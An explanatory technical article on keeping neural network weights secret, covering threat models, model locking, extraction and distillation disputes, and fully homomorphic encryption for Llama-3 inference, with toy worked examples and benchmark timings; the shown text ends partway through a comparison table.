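# Protecting neural network weights with encryption, scrambling and hardware keys

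## What has to be kept secret, and from whom

Weight protection is the branch of computer security that deals with a neural network's weights, the numbers it learns during training. Training a large network can cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the trained network is as easy as copying any other large file. Owners want to keep the weights secret, or at least make a stolen copy useless. Researchers have tried encrypting the weights, scrambling them in secret ways, training networks to depend on a key, and using special hardware.

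Weights are hard to keep secret because a network is useful only while it runs, and it often runs on a machine that belongs to someone else, such as a rented server, a phone or a customer's data centre.

### Weights, and why a copy of them is enough

A neural network turns lists of numbers into other lists of numbers in a series of steps, or layers. The main operation in most layers is a matrix multiplication, y = Wx. Here x is the list that enters the layer, y is the list that leaves it, and W is a table of weights. With two inputs and two outputs it might look like this:

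$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 0.5 & 3 \end{pmatrix},\qquad x = \begin{pmatrix} 4 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix},\qquad Wx = \begin{pmatrix} 2\cdot 4 - 1\cdot 1 \\ 0.5\cdot 4 + 3\cdot 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 7 \\ 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each row of W produces one output. The layer then usually applies a simple non-linear function, such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. The architecture specifies how many layers there are, how wide they are and how they connect. Training adjusts the numbers in W over an enormous number of examples until the outputs are good, so everything the network learns is stored in those numbers. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion of them, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

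RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, points out that a thief who has the file needs only the architecture and enough computing power to run the model. Running a model was already cheap in 2024, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Keeping the architecture secret gives little protection, because it is a small piece of information, many employees need to know it, and the structure of the weights may reveal it. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024.

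Weights are easier to protect than research know-how because an owner can isolate a weight file and guard it, while know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). If the weights leak, however, some of the know-how may leak too, because weights can reveal some of the algorithmic innovations that went into them.

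### Storage, transfer and use

An attacker can get at the file while it is stored on a disk, while it travels over a network, or while a processor is calculating with it. Ordinary encryption works well in the first two cases, because it makes the file unreadable without the key and runs so fast that users rarely notice.

The third moment is different, because arithmetic on noise yields noise. Suppose a toy cipher adds a secret number to each of the four weights above:

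$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 2 \\ -3 & 1 \end{pmatrix},\qquad W + K = \begin{pmatrix} 7 & 1 \\ -2.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+K)\,x = \begin{pmatrix} 29 \\ -6 \end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying by weights encrypted with an ordinary cipher gives a garbled result, so the usual remedy is to decrypt them first, which puts the plain weights in the computer's memory. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) says that the company's own model files must be decrypted and deployed before anyone can use them. Whoever controls the machine while the weights are decrypted can copy them from memory, and may find the key there as well.

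There are ways around this. Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets a computer calculate on data without decrypting it, but the calculation is much slower. The weights can also be scrambled in a way that lets someone with the key correct the result after the multiplication. In the toy example, anyone who knows K can compute Kx = (22, −11) and subtract it from (29, −6) to get (7, 5). Or the machine can decrypt the weights somewhere its owner cannot inspect.

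A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a processor. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three properties of a TEE. The hardware prevents even the operating system's core from accessing the TEE's memory. It disables debugging tools that could be used to observe or alter the program. It can also issue a signed statement, called an attestation, that the TEE is running the code the owner expects, so the owner can withhold the decryption key until the attestation arrives. Intel SGX, AMD SEV and Arm TrustZone are widely used examples in ordinary processors, and some recent GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculation, now offer the same kind of protection. All of this depends on the chip maker having built the isolation correctly.

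### Four adversaries

"Secret" means little until one says from whom. Four adversaries recur in the research, and they see very different things.

The company that rents out a cloud server controls its disks, its operating system and the building it stands in. Without special protection, the company can read the weights, every input and every output. The model's owner wants to hide the weights from it, and the user wants to hide the prompts and answers, possibly from the model's owner as well. A scheme can meet one of these goals without meeting the other. Security proofs often assume that the server is honest-but-curious, meaning that its operator follows the protocol but tries to learn secrets from the data it sees. This is reasonable for a large company with a reputation to lose, but it excludes an operator that deliberately returns wrong results to see what happens next.

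**A customer who owns the device** running the model, such as a phone or a factory camera, has physical access to it and as much time as needed to attack it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, assume this attacker can see the code, parameters, memory and intermediate results. The attacker can also take physical measurements. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, describe attackers who hold a probe near a chip and infer a network's architecture or parameters from its power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. The owner can also query the working model, often without anyone counting the queries.

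**A client who only sends queries** has oracle access, meaning they can send inputs to a working copy of the model and see the outputs. How much this reveals depends on the output. A classifier may return a probability for every possible answer, or only the most likely label. In *No Privacy Left Outside*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) checked 24 popular Android apps that run models on the phone, and all of them returned only the label. A language model returns whole paragraphs. If the model runs on the provider's servers, the provider can at least count queries, charge for them and refuse suspicious ones.

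Locked models are a defence against a thief who has the model file but no working copy. A locked model is a network whose published weights are meant to work well only for someone who holds a secret key, which may be a string of bits, a special input or a physical property of one chip. In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has the parameters and the architecture but lacks the authorised hardware. Such a thief can study every stored number at leisure but has never seen the model give a correct answer.

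One person can be two of these attackers at once. A thief who also subscribes to the service has the file and can query the working model, so protection designed against someone with only the file may fail.

### Keys, and what the attacker already has

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must remain secure even if the whole system falls into enemy hands. In the modern form of his principle, the defender may assume that only the key is secret. For a neural network, the defender should assume that the attacker knows the architecture, has read the paper describing the scrambling, and has the code. This is a fair assumption about software that ships on a million devices. An owner can also replace a leaked key far more easily than a leaked method.

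A scheme needs a very large number of possible keys to resist guessing, and papers often quote that number, but it isn't enough. With a good cipher, a key that is wrong in a single bit produces only noise, so the attacker never learns that a guess was close. Many neural networks, however, still work tolerably with a small share of their weights wrong. If each part of a key affects only its own part of the network, an attacker may be able to guess one part at a time and watch the accuracy rise. The total number of keys is then a poor measure of the work involved.

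The attacker often starts with something better than a guess, too. Many companies do not train from nothing. They take a public checkpoint, meaning openly released weights, and fine-tune it, which is to say that they train it a little further on private data. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly. If the public version of the small matrix above had been

$$W_{\text{public}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.9 & -1.1 \\ 0.5 & 2.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

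then anyone could compute (6.5, 4.8) where the private model gives (7, 5), without breaking anything. The public matrix also shows a codebreaker roughly what the hidden one looks like, which helps in undoing a scrambling.

Nor does the attacker need to recover every weight. Joud and colleagues distinguish two aims. Fidelity means matching the original's predictions, mistakes included. Accuracy means doing well at the task. A thief with commercial motives usually wants accuracy, and for that a surrogate model will do: a reconstruction that performs about as well as the protected one. Zhou and colleagues turn this into a winning condition for the attacker,

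$$\mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{surrogate}}) \ \geq\ \mathrm{Acc}(M_{\text{victim}}) - \delta$$

where Acc is accuracy on a set of test questions and δ is the shortfall one is prepared to tolerate. A scheme can keep every individual weight secret and still lose by this standard.

The usual last step is a fine-tuning attack. The attacker retrains the locked or partly recovered model on a little data until its accuracy returns, without finding the key. Zhou and colleagues assume the attacker can collect labelled examples by querying the deployed model, amounting to at most 1% of the original training data. The attack can work because a scrambled network may still contain much of what it learned, and repairing it may take far less data than training from scratch.

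Many papers report that a locked model's accuracy without the key falls to the level of random guessing. That shows the stolen model is useless before the thief retrains it. A stricter test gives the thief a modest dataset and some computing time to retrain the stolen model, then compares it with a model trained on the same data from random weights or from the public checkpoint. If the stolen weights give the thief no advantage, the lock has held against that attack.

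Watermarking, which the literature often treats together with locks, helps an owner support a claim of ownership but doesn't stop a thief from running the model at full quality. The owner trains the network to give prearranged odd answers to a few secret inputs, or hides a pattern in the weights, and can later test a suspicious copy for the mark. This helps only if the owner finds the copy and a court or business partner will act on the evidence.

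### What the outputs give away

Anyone allowed to query a model can learn about its weights from the outputs, however well the owner hides the weights themselves. For example, the two-by-two layer returns (2, 0.5), the first column of W, for the input (1, 0), and (−1, 3), the second column, for the input (0, 1). Two permitted queries therefore reveal all four weights, and no encryption of W can prevent this.

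The non-linear steps in real networks make this harder, though not always impossible. Joud and colleagues describe an attack on networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units. The attackers search for inputs that bring exactly one unit to the point where it switches between zero and a positive value. The model's behaviour around that point reveals that unit's weights, and the attackers repeat the search for every unit to rebuild the layer's whole matrix. Later work extended the method to networks with more hidden layers.

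Copying a model's performance doesn't require such precision. In distillation, a "teacher" model answers many questions and a developer trains a "student" model on the answers. A Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), describes an example from a 2024 paper. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Distillation can transfer selected skills cheaply, but it can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student still needs its own computing power.

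By 2026 this had become a dispute between governments. On 8 September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly did this as customers, buying premium subscriptions in bulk, sharing them among teams, and sending requests through grey-market proxies to get around regional restrictions. The agencies concede that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but they object to the scale of these campaigns, their targets and the breach of the providers' terms of use.

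China rejected the accusation the next day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to its own "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at U.S. claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by BNN Bloomberg. The Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chen and Li (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, add that the advisory offered no evidence. Some of the advisory's dates are odd, since it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, among the models DeepSeek allegedly distilled by the middle of that year.

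Sources also disagree about how much distillation matters. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation is not illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026) reports White House science adviser Michael Kratsios's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not last.

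This alleged copying relied on answers obtained through ordinary access to the models, so keeping the weights perfectly secret would not have stopped it. The agencies instead recommend watching for unusual accounts, sharing intelligence between companies, and subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers.

Some designers of protection schemes acknowledge that their schemes do not stop an attacker from copying a model through queries. Clifford and colleagues write that their locks "in no way prevent" such extraction. Zhang and colleagues take as their upper bound on protection a model that sits entirely inside a TEE and returns only labels, and they do not try to stop what the labels reveal. Hiding the weights still helps a good deal. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the attacker's queries numbered fewer than 1% of the training examples, and copies made with the weights in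 plain view were about four times as accurate as copies made from labels alone.

We can judge a protection scheme by asking what it hides, from whom, how much overhead it adds, and what assumptions it relies on. Ordinary disk encryption, for example, hides the weight file from someone who steals the disk. It causes almost no slowdown, and it relies on the cipher being sound and the key being stored elsewhere.

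## Running Llama 3 on encrypted prompts: how homomorphic encryption works and what it costs

Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server run a neural network on a prompt it cannot read. The user's computer encrypts the prompt and uploads it, the server does the network's arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, and the user's computer decrypts the result. By late 2026 several research groups had done this with Llama-3-8B, an openly released language model from Meta with about eight billion weights. An encrypted run takes minutes, while an ordinary run takes a fraction of a second.

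In all of these systems, the server holds the weights unencrypted. FHE, as researchers now use it for language models, hides the prompt from the server but does not hide the weights from whoever controls the server. The client never receives the weights, but that is also true of an ordinary online chatbot. FHE is still relevant to protecting weights because schemes that encrypt them too build on the same operations.

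### Hiding numbers behind noise

The security of FHE rests on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). Suppose someone has a secret list of numbers s₁, …, sₙ and publishes many equations of the form

$$b = a_1 s_1 + a_2 s_2 + \dots + a_n s_n + e \pmod q$$

The numbers a₁, …, aₙ are random and public, and e is a small random error that stays secret. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Without the errors, an attacker could find the secret from about n equations by the elimination method taught in school. The errors prevent this because each elimination step multiplies and adds them, so they soon grow as large as q and hide the answer. Cryptographers assume that no efficient method of finding the secret exists when n is large, but nobody has proved it.

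To turn this into a cipher, the user hides a message behind the random-looking sum. Here is a toy version with a single secret number, s = 7, and q = 1,000. To encrypt 4, the user first multiplies it by a scaling factor Δ = 10, so that the error will land in the last digit. The user then picks a = 123 and e = 1 at random and computes

$$b = -a s + \Delta\cdot 4 + e = -861 + 40 + 1 \equiv 180 \pmod{1000}$$

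The ciphertext is the pair (123, 180). The key holder computes as + b = 861 + 180 = 1,041, which leaves 41 mod 1,000, and divides by 10 to get 4.1, which is close enough to 4. A single secret number below 1,000 is easy to guess, so real keys have thousands of entries.

Ciphertexts can be added without the key. A ciphertext of 3, made with a = 456 and e = −2, is (456, 836). Adding the two pairs gives (579, 16), which decrypts to 579 · 7 + 16 = 4,069, or 69 mod 1,000. That stands for 6.9, while the true answer is 7. The result is off because the errors are added along with the messages, as they will be in every later addition.

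Plain LWE is bulky, since each pair hides one number behind n random ones. The ring version replaces the numbers a, s, e and the message with polynomials that have N coefficients each, and sets Xᴺ = −1 so that products never grow longer than N coefficients. One such pair amounts to N noisy equations at once. The encryption formula keeps its shape:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(m) = (a,\; -a\cdot s + m + e \bmod Q)$$

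According to *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026), N is typically 65,536 and the secret's coefficients are all −1, 0 or 1. The sizes are chosen for 128-bit security, meaning the best known attack would take around 2¹²⁸ steps. The extra structure in ring-LWE might in principle help an attacker, so its hardness is a separate assumption. The joint statement that Anthropic and OpenAI published in December 2026 about weaknesses in some of the internet's cryptography names no algorithms and says that the newer US post-quantum standards are unaffected, so it doesn't show whether CKKS is affected.

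### Arithmetic on slots

Most FHE work on neural networks uses CKKS, a 2017 scheme named after its inventors, Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song. CKKS treats the encryption error as one more rounding error, which suits neural networks because they already run on rounded numbers.

Before encrypting a vector, the client encodes it as a polynomial whose values at N/2 fixed points are the vector's entries, then multiplies the coefficients by Δ and rounds them to whole numbers. If two polynomials have the values 3 and 5 at some point, their sum has the value 8 there and their product has the value 15. Adding or multiplying the polynomials therefore adds or multiplies the vectors entry by entry. Each entry occupies a "slot". With N = 65,536, a ciphertext has 32,768 slots, and a single operation acts on all of them at once.

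Multiplying by an unencrypted weight is the easier kind of multiplication. In the toy cipher, the server encodes the weight 0.5 as 5 and multiplies both halves of the ciphertext of 4 by it, which gives (615, 900). This decrypts to 205. Both numbers were scaled up by 10, so the result is divided by 100 to give 2.05, close to the exact answer of 2.

Multiplying two ciphertexts is harder. The server needs something that will decrypt to the product of the two messages, and expanding that product gives

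$$(a_1 s + b_1)(a_2 s + b_2) = a_1a_2\,s^2 + (a_1b_2 + a_2b_1)\,s + b_1b_2$$

There is now a term in s², which doesn't fit in the ordinary two-part ciphertext. The client therefore gives the server an evaluation key in advance, which is an encryption of s² under s. The server uses it to convert the ciphertext back to two parts without learning s, a step called key switching. Key switching is one of the slower operations, which is a good reason to leave the weights unencrypted if nobody needs them hidden from the server. The seven weight matrices in each Llama layer then need only the easier kind of multiplication, between an encrypted value and an unencrypted one. Multiplying two encrypted values is still necessary when both derive from the prompt, as in attention, which relates each token to the earlier ones.

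The slots of one ciphertext do not mix by themselves, but a dot product needs a sum across them. For this CKKS has rotation, which shifts every entry round by a chosen number of places. Rotation also needs key switching, because it alters the key along with the message. Take an encrypted x = (1, 2, 3, 4) and unencrypted weights w = (2, 0, 1, 3). The server multiplies slot by slot, adds a copy rotated by two places, then adds a copy of the result rotated by one:

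$$\begin{aligned}
(1,2,3,4)\odot(2,0,1,3) &= (2,0,3,12)\\
(2,0,3,12)+(3,12,2,0) &= (5,12,5,12)\\
(5,12,5,12)+(12,5,12,5) &= (17,17,17,17)
\end{aligned}$$

Every slot now contains 17, which is 1·2 + 2·0 + 3·1 + 4·3. Doubling the length of the vector adds one rotation, so a vector of 4,096 entries, the width of Llama-3-8B, requires twelve.

Twelve rotations for each of 4,096 rows would still be a lot. A common trick is to store a matrix by its diagonals, which wrap round at the edge. The small matrix W from the previous section, with rows (2, −1) and (0.5, 3), has the diagonals (2, 3) and (−1, 0.5). For x = (4, 1) the server computes

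$$(2,3)\odot(4,1) + (-1,0.5)\odot(1,4) = (8,3)+(-1,2) = (7,5)$$

This gives the correct product with one rotation instead of one per row. Grouping the rotations makes their number grow with the square root of the matrix's width rather than with the width itself. In *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026), the server also fills unused slots with extra copies of the vector, and needs 52 rotations instead of 252 to multiply it by a 4,096-wide matrix. Much of the research on encrypted inference is about such packing schemes.

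### Levels and bootstrapping

The product in the toy multiplication carries the scaling factor Δ twice, and the scale would keep growing with every further multiplication. CKKS prevents this by rescaling, in which the server divides both the ciphertext and its modulus by Δ. In the toy, 205 becomes about 20 and the modulus falls from 1,000 to 100. Multiplying by 0.5 again would give about 100, which is too large for the new modulus.

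Each multiplication in a chain thus uses up one "level" of a fixed budget, while additions and rotations use none. The designer can't start with an arbitrarily large modulus, because for a given N a larger modulus makes the underlying LWE problem easier to solve. Yu and colleagues put the total modulus at 1,763 bits for 128-bit security with N = 65,536.

A language model needs far more multiplications in a row than this allows, so the server must periodically refresh its ciphertexts, a step called bootstrapping. The server takes a ciphertext whose modulus has shrunk to Q₀, too small for further multiplications, and reinterprets it under a large modulus. Decrypting it would then give the message plus some unknown multiple of Q₀, because the small modulus that used to discard such multiples is gone. To remove that multiple, the server must compute the remainder after division by Q₀, using only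 additions and multiplications on encrypted values. It does this with a polynomial that approximates a sine wave with period Q₀, because the sine wave is almost proportional to the remainder near whole multiples of Q₀.

Bootstrapping also uses up levels. Yu and colleagues' parameters leave 13 levels for the network and use 15 for bootstrapping: four to move the polynomial's coefficients into slots, eight to take the remainder and three to move the result back. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a time of 18.8 milliseconds for one bootstrap on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU. A model needs a great many bootstraps, often one after another, so these times add up.

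### Why softmax has to become a polynomial

Additions and multiplications can only produce polynomials, and Llama's layers contain three functions that aren't polynomials. RMSNorm divides a vector by the square root of its mean square. SiLU, the activation function, is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Softmax turns attention scores into positive weights that sum to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The server has to replace all three with polynomial approximations.

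*Crypto-Nets* (Xie, Bilenko and colleagues, 2014) was the first paper to propose running neural networks on encrypted data this way. It also identified the main difficulty, that degrees multiply when polynomials feed into one another, so l layers of degree d make a polynomial of degree dˡ. Xie and colleagues worked without bootstrapping and therefore recommended networks with very few layers. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues, 2016) reported 99% accuracy on handwritten digits and about 59,000 predictions an hour on a single PC. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, each with several non-linear steps, so it needs bootstrapping, and what matters then is how much computation each polynomial takes.

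A polynomial can imitate another function well only over a limited interval. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, makes a simple example. On the interval from −1 to 1, the best quadratic approximation is

$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x + \tfrac{1}{16}$$

and it is never wrong by more than 1/16. At x = −10, however, it gives about 45 where ReLU gives 0. Stretching the quadratic to cover −10 to 10 raises the worst error to 10/16. Getting back to 1/16 would take a polynomial of much higher degree.

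Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, give a general version of this trade-off. For an interval of half-width h and a permitted error τ, a sufficient degree is

$$d \;\ge\; h\left(\frac{C}{\tau}\right)^{1/s}$$

where s measures how smooth the function is and C is a constant that depends on the function. Doubling the interval doubles the degree that the bound calls for. For a function with a sharp corner like ReLU, s is 1, and halving the permitted error doubles the degree as well. The bound guarantees success and can overstate the need, since smooth functions such as the exponential get by with much less.

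Degree matters because a polynomial of degree d uses about log₂(d + 1) levels, rounded up, and a number of ciphertext multiplications that grows with √d. A degree-15 polynomial uses four levels and a degree-128 polynomial uses eight. A narrower input interval can allow a lower degree. *FIONA* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restricted the weights of a small image classifier to three values, which reduced the range of inputs to one ReLU from ±3.17 to ±1.90. A quadratic on the narrower range had a typical error of 0.086, compared with 0.117 for a degree-4 polynomial on the wider one.

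Softmax gets special treatment, because exponentials of attention scores cover a huge range. The server shifts the scores by a fixed estimate of their maximum and divides them by a power of two, say 4, so that the exponential needs to be accurate only over a short interval. It then undoes the division with an identity:

$$\mathrm{Softmax}(2x)_i = \frac{\mathrm{Softmax}(x)_i^2}{\sum_j \mathrm{Softmax}(x)_j^2}$$

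If the softmax of x is (1/3, 2/3), for instance, squaring gives (1/9, 4/9), and dividing by their sum gives (1/5, 4/5), which is the softmax of 2x. Each round doubles x, so two rounds undo a division of x by 4. Fan and colleagues use two rounds in most layers and five in the last. Each round divides each row of scores by only one number, so the server can pack those numbers into a few ciphertexts and do the compute-intensive approximation of division there.

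Language models are harder to run this way because they produce outliers, a few internal values that are far larger than the rest. An ordinary program could handle these values separately, but an FHE server can't identify which slots contain them. It has to apply the same polynomial to every slot, over a range wide enough to include the largest value that might occur. Outliers also affect bootstrapping, which quickly loses precision when slot values fall outside the range from −1 to 1.

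Park and colleagues found inputs to RMSNorm as large as 2,244 in Llama-2-7B, an older model of similar size. Such extreme values appear when certain special tokens first occur in a prompt. Putting those tokens in front of every prompt and computing their effect beforehand reduced the largest RMSNorm input to 7.65. The tokens are the same for everyone, so their effect can be computed without encryption.

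Other outliers keep turning up in the same coordinates, and Park and colleagues spread them out by rotating the vector space. (This is a geometrical rotation and has nothing to do with the shifting of slots.) Multiplying the vector (8, 0) by

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

gives (5.66, 5.66), which has a smaller maximum. Replacing the next weight matrix W by WR⁻¹ leaves the model's output unchanged, and the owner can do that once in advance. In one linear layer the two remedies together cut the largest output from 311 to 1.92, while each of them alone left it above 12.

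Researchers have to measure how much error a model tolerates. Park and colleagues added artificial noise to Llama-3-8B and tracked its perplexity, a score for how badly a model predicts text. An error of 2⁻⁹ raised perplexity from 6.13 to 6.33, while 2⁻¹² made no difference. Fan and colleagues then found that a uniform limit of 2⁻¹² was stricter than necessary. Allowing SiLU an error of about 0.02 cut the total degree of its 32 polynomials from 2,048 to 736. Replacing the exact functions with polynomials raised perplexity on a short test from 12.67 to 12.79, whether or not they relaxed the limits.

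The intervals come from running the model on sample text and adding a margin, 20% in Fan and colleagues' case. Two general collections of text produced very similar ranges overall, though the ranges differed at some positions in the network. A sufficiently unusual prompt could still push a value outside its interval, where the polynomial becomes inaccurate, as the quadratic did at −10. The server cannot detect when this happens.

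### Minutes for a prompt

A language model first processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of its answer, a phase called prefill. It then generates the remaining tokens one at a time. Most of the published timings cover prefill.

Themis, a system that Fan and colleagues released in September 2026, processes an encrypted 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds on one H100 GPU, using 58.9 GiB of its memory. Their own adaptation of THOR, a 2025 system built for the much smaller language model BERT, took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. The timing covers all 32 layers but excludes client-side encryption.

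Most of the gain came from spending less time preparing the weights. The weights are not encrypted, but the server must still encode them as polynomials before it can multiply ciphertexts by them. In the THOR-style version, this preparation took 28 of the 44 seconds that one layer spent on matrix multiplication. THOR's layout ties each encoded weight to one position in the data, so the server prepares the same numbers repeatedly. Themis arranges the data so that the server can reuse an encoded weight for several ciphertexts. In the first layer, preparation fell from 30.3 seconds to 1.1.

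The headline figure is less reliable than it looks, for two reasons. Fan and colleagues left a placeholder for the perplexity of the fully encrypted run and report only that three encrypted runs on one 128-token prompt all gave the expected next token. Their parameters also imply a modulus of about 2,200 bits with N = 65,536, well above the 1,763 bits that Yu and colleagues give for 128-bit security. If the printed values are right, Themis runs at a lower security level than its rivals, and a fair comparison would need different settings.

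TurboFHE (You et al., November 2026) is considerably faster. Prefill for 128 encrypted tokens takes 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight, after which the user has one token of the answer. TurboFHE uses a Llama-3 version of Park and colleagues' method and adds a compiler that divides the work among the GPUs. Eight GPUs are only 3.7 times as fast as one because parts of the calculation have to wait for one another, especially the chains of bootstraps in softmax and normalisation. The final internal values differed from the unencrypted ones by a relative error of 0.00035.

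Earlier systems were evidently slow partly because of their software. When You and colleagues ran THOR's BERT program through TurboFHE on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU, with the same encryption parameters and polynomials, it took 24.6 seconds. THOR's developers had reported 602 seconds.

Park and colleagues handle longer prompts by encrypting only the sensitive end and sending the long, harmless context before it as plain text. For a 4,096-token prompt with the last 128 tokens encrypted, prefill for Llama-2-7B took 85 seconds on eight RTX 4090 consumer graphics cards. This suits someone asking a private question about a public document, but it doesn't help when the document itself is secret.

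### Another minute and a half for every word

Cachemir is the best guide to how the rest of the answer is generated. Ordinary language models store intermediate results for all earlier tokens in a "KV cache", so they don't have to recompute them for each new token. Earlier FHE systems could not easily add to this cache because their packing assumed a fixed length. Yu and colleagues designed a layout that lets the server append encrypted entries as the answer grows.

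With it, one token from Llama-3-8B takes 1.61 minutes on an A100, so a 200-token answer, a longish paragraph, would take more than five hours. Park and colleagues report 33 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B on their eight consumer cards, so an answer of that length would take just under two hours.

The Cachemir figure is an estimate, since Yu and colleagues timed the parts of the model separately and added up the times. Memory may be the bigger obstacle. The encoded weights take up hundreds of gigabytes, compared with about 16 GB for the ordinary file, and the A100 GPU they used has only 80 GB of memory. A working server would need several GPUs or have to reload or re-encode weights for every token.

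Bootstrapping takes 59% of Cachemir's time per token. But Peng and colleagues looked at four published profiles of encrypted inference and found that calculation with the plaintext weights took between 51% and 68% of the time. None of those four workloads is a language model generating text token by token, where only one vector passes through the weights at each step, so there is less matrix work. An improvement that speeds up prefill may therefore do little for generation.

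The ratios below compare the encrypted running time with the least time the model could take unencrypted. A GPU has to read every weight from its memory at least once, and Llama-3-8B's weights take up about 16 GB at 16 bits each. Memory speed is 3.35 terabytes per second on the H100 and 2.04 on the A100 (You et al.), so the reading alone takes about 4.8 and 7.8 milliseconds, respectively. Real unencrypted programs take longer, so the ratios are upper limits on the slowdown.

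| Work on Llama-3-8B | GPU | Encrypted | Unencrypted, at least | Slowdown, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128-token prompt, THOR-style baseline | H100 | 1,651.9 s | 4.8 ms | 350,000 |
| 128-token prompt, Themis | H100 | 366.4 s | 4.8 ms | 77,000 |
| 128-token prompt, TurboFHE | H100 | 94.5 s | 4.8 ms | 20,000 |
| One generated token, Cachemir | A100 | 96.6 s | 7.8 ms | 12,000 |

Even if an ordinary run took ten times as long as the floor, TurboFHE would still be about 2,000 times slower than that run. A hospital might accept that delay if it had one short question and no other lawful way to ask it. But it is too slow for a chatbot, and even less practical for an agent that produces thousands of tokens per task.

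### Whose secret it is

With Themis, Fan and colleagues aim to protect the prompt and everything computed from it against a server they assume is honest but curious. They treat the architecture, the weights, the length of the prompt and the running time as public, and write, "nor do we protect the server's model weights". This doesn't matter for Llama, since anyone can download its weights.

Yu and colleagues consider a commercial provider that wants to keep its proprietary model from its clients. Their server also holds the model in plaintext. The weights are protected because they stay on the server, but the decrypted answers can still reveal something about them. If the provider rents that server from a cloud company, the company can copy the weights from memory, just as it could without FHE.

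Encrypted prompts may even make a valuable model slightly harder to protect, because the provider can no longer recognise a distillation campaign by reading the questions.

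## Encrypting the weights as well, and what a client can still learn

A company that trains a model and rents a cloud server to run it may not trust the cloud company with the weights. The systems in the previous section don't solve this, because their servers hold the weights unencrypted. The owner can instead encrypt the weights with the same FHE scheme as the prompt and upload only ciphertexts. The server then multiplies encrypted weights by encrypted inputs without being able to read either.

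Encrypting the weights as well makes the calculation two to four times slower in most published tests. Deciding who holds the key is harder, because the key that decrypts the answers also decrypts the weights.

### The price of an encrypted weight

In the toy cipher from the previous section, with s = 7, a modulus of 1,000 and a scaling factor of 10, the pair (123, 180) encrypts the input 4. Suppose the server must multiply that input by 2, the top-left weight of the matrix W. If the weight is plain, the server just multiplies both halves of the pair by 20.

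If the owner has encrypted the weight as (200, 619), the server must multiply every half of one pair by every half of the other. It gets a three-part ciphertext, which decrypts like this:

$$600\,s^2 + 137\,s + 420 = 29{,}400 + 959 + 420 = 30{,}779 \equiv 779 \pmod{1000}$$

That stands for 7.79, close to the true answer of 8. The server has done four multiplications instead of two, and it still needs a key switch to remove the s² term. It can reduce the number of key switches by adding up many products first and switching the sum once. Encrypted weights also use more memory, because each consists of two polynomials, while an encoded plain weight needs only one.

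Jain, Nandakumar and colleagues (2021) consider this situation in *Efficient CNN Building Blocks for Encrypted Data*, giving the example of a start-up that runs its service on Amazon's or Google's cloud. They built a small network that recognises handwritten digits, with one convolutional layer (which slides small filters over the image) and one fully connected layer. Classifying a single image took 2.5 seconds with unencrypted weights and 8.8 seconds with encrypted ones.

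Aharoni, Adir and colleagues (2020) made the same comparison using *HeLayers*, an IBM software library. They tested CryptoNets, the digit classifier from the previous section, and a version of AlexNet, a much larger image classifier, which they trained on CT scans.

| Network | Images at once | Plain weights | Encrypted weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues' digit classifier | 1 | 2.5 s | 8.8 s | 3.5 |
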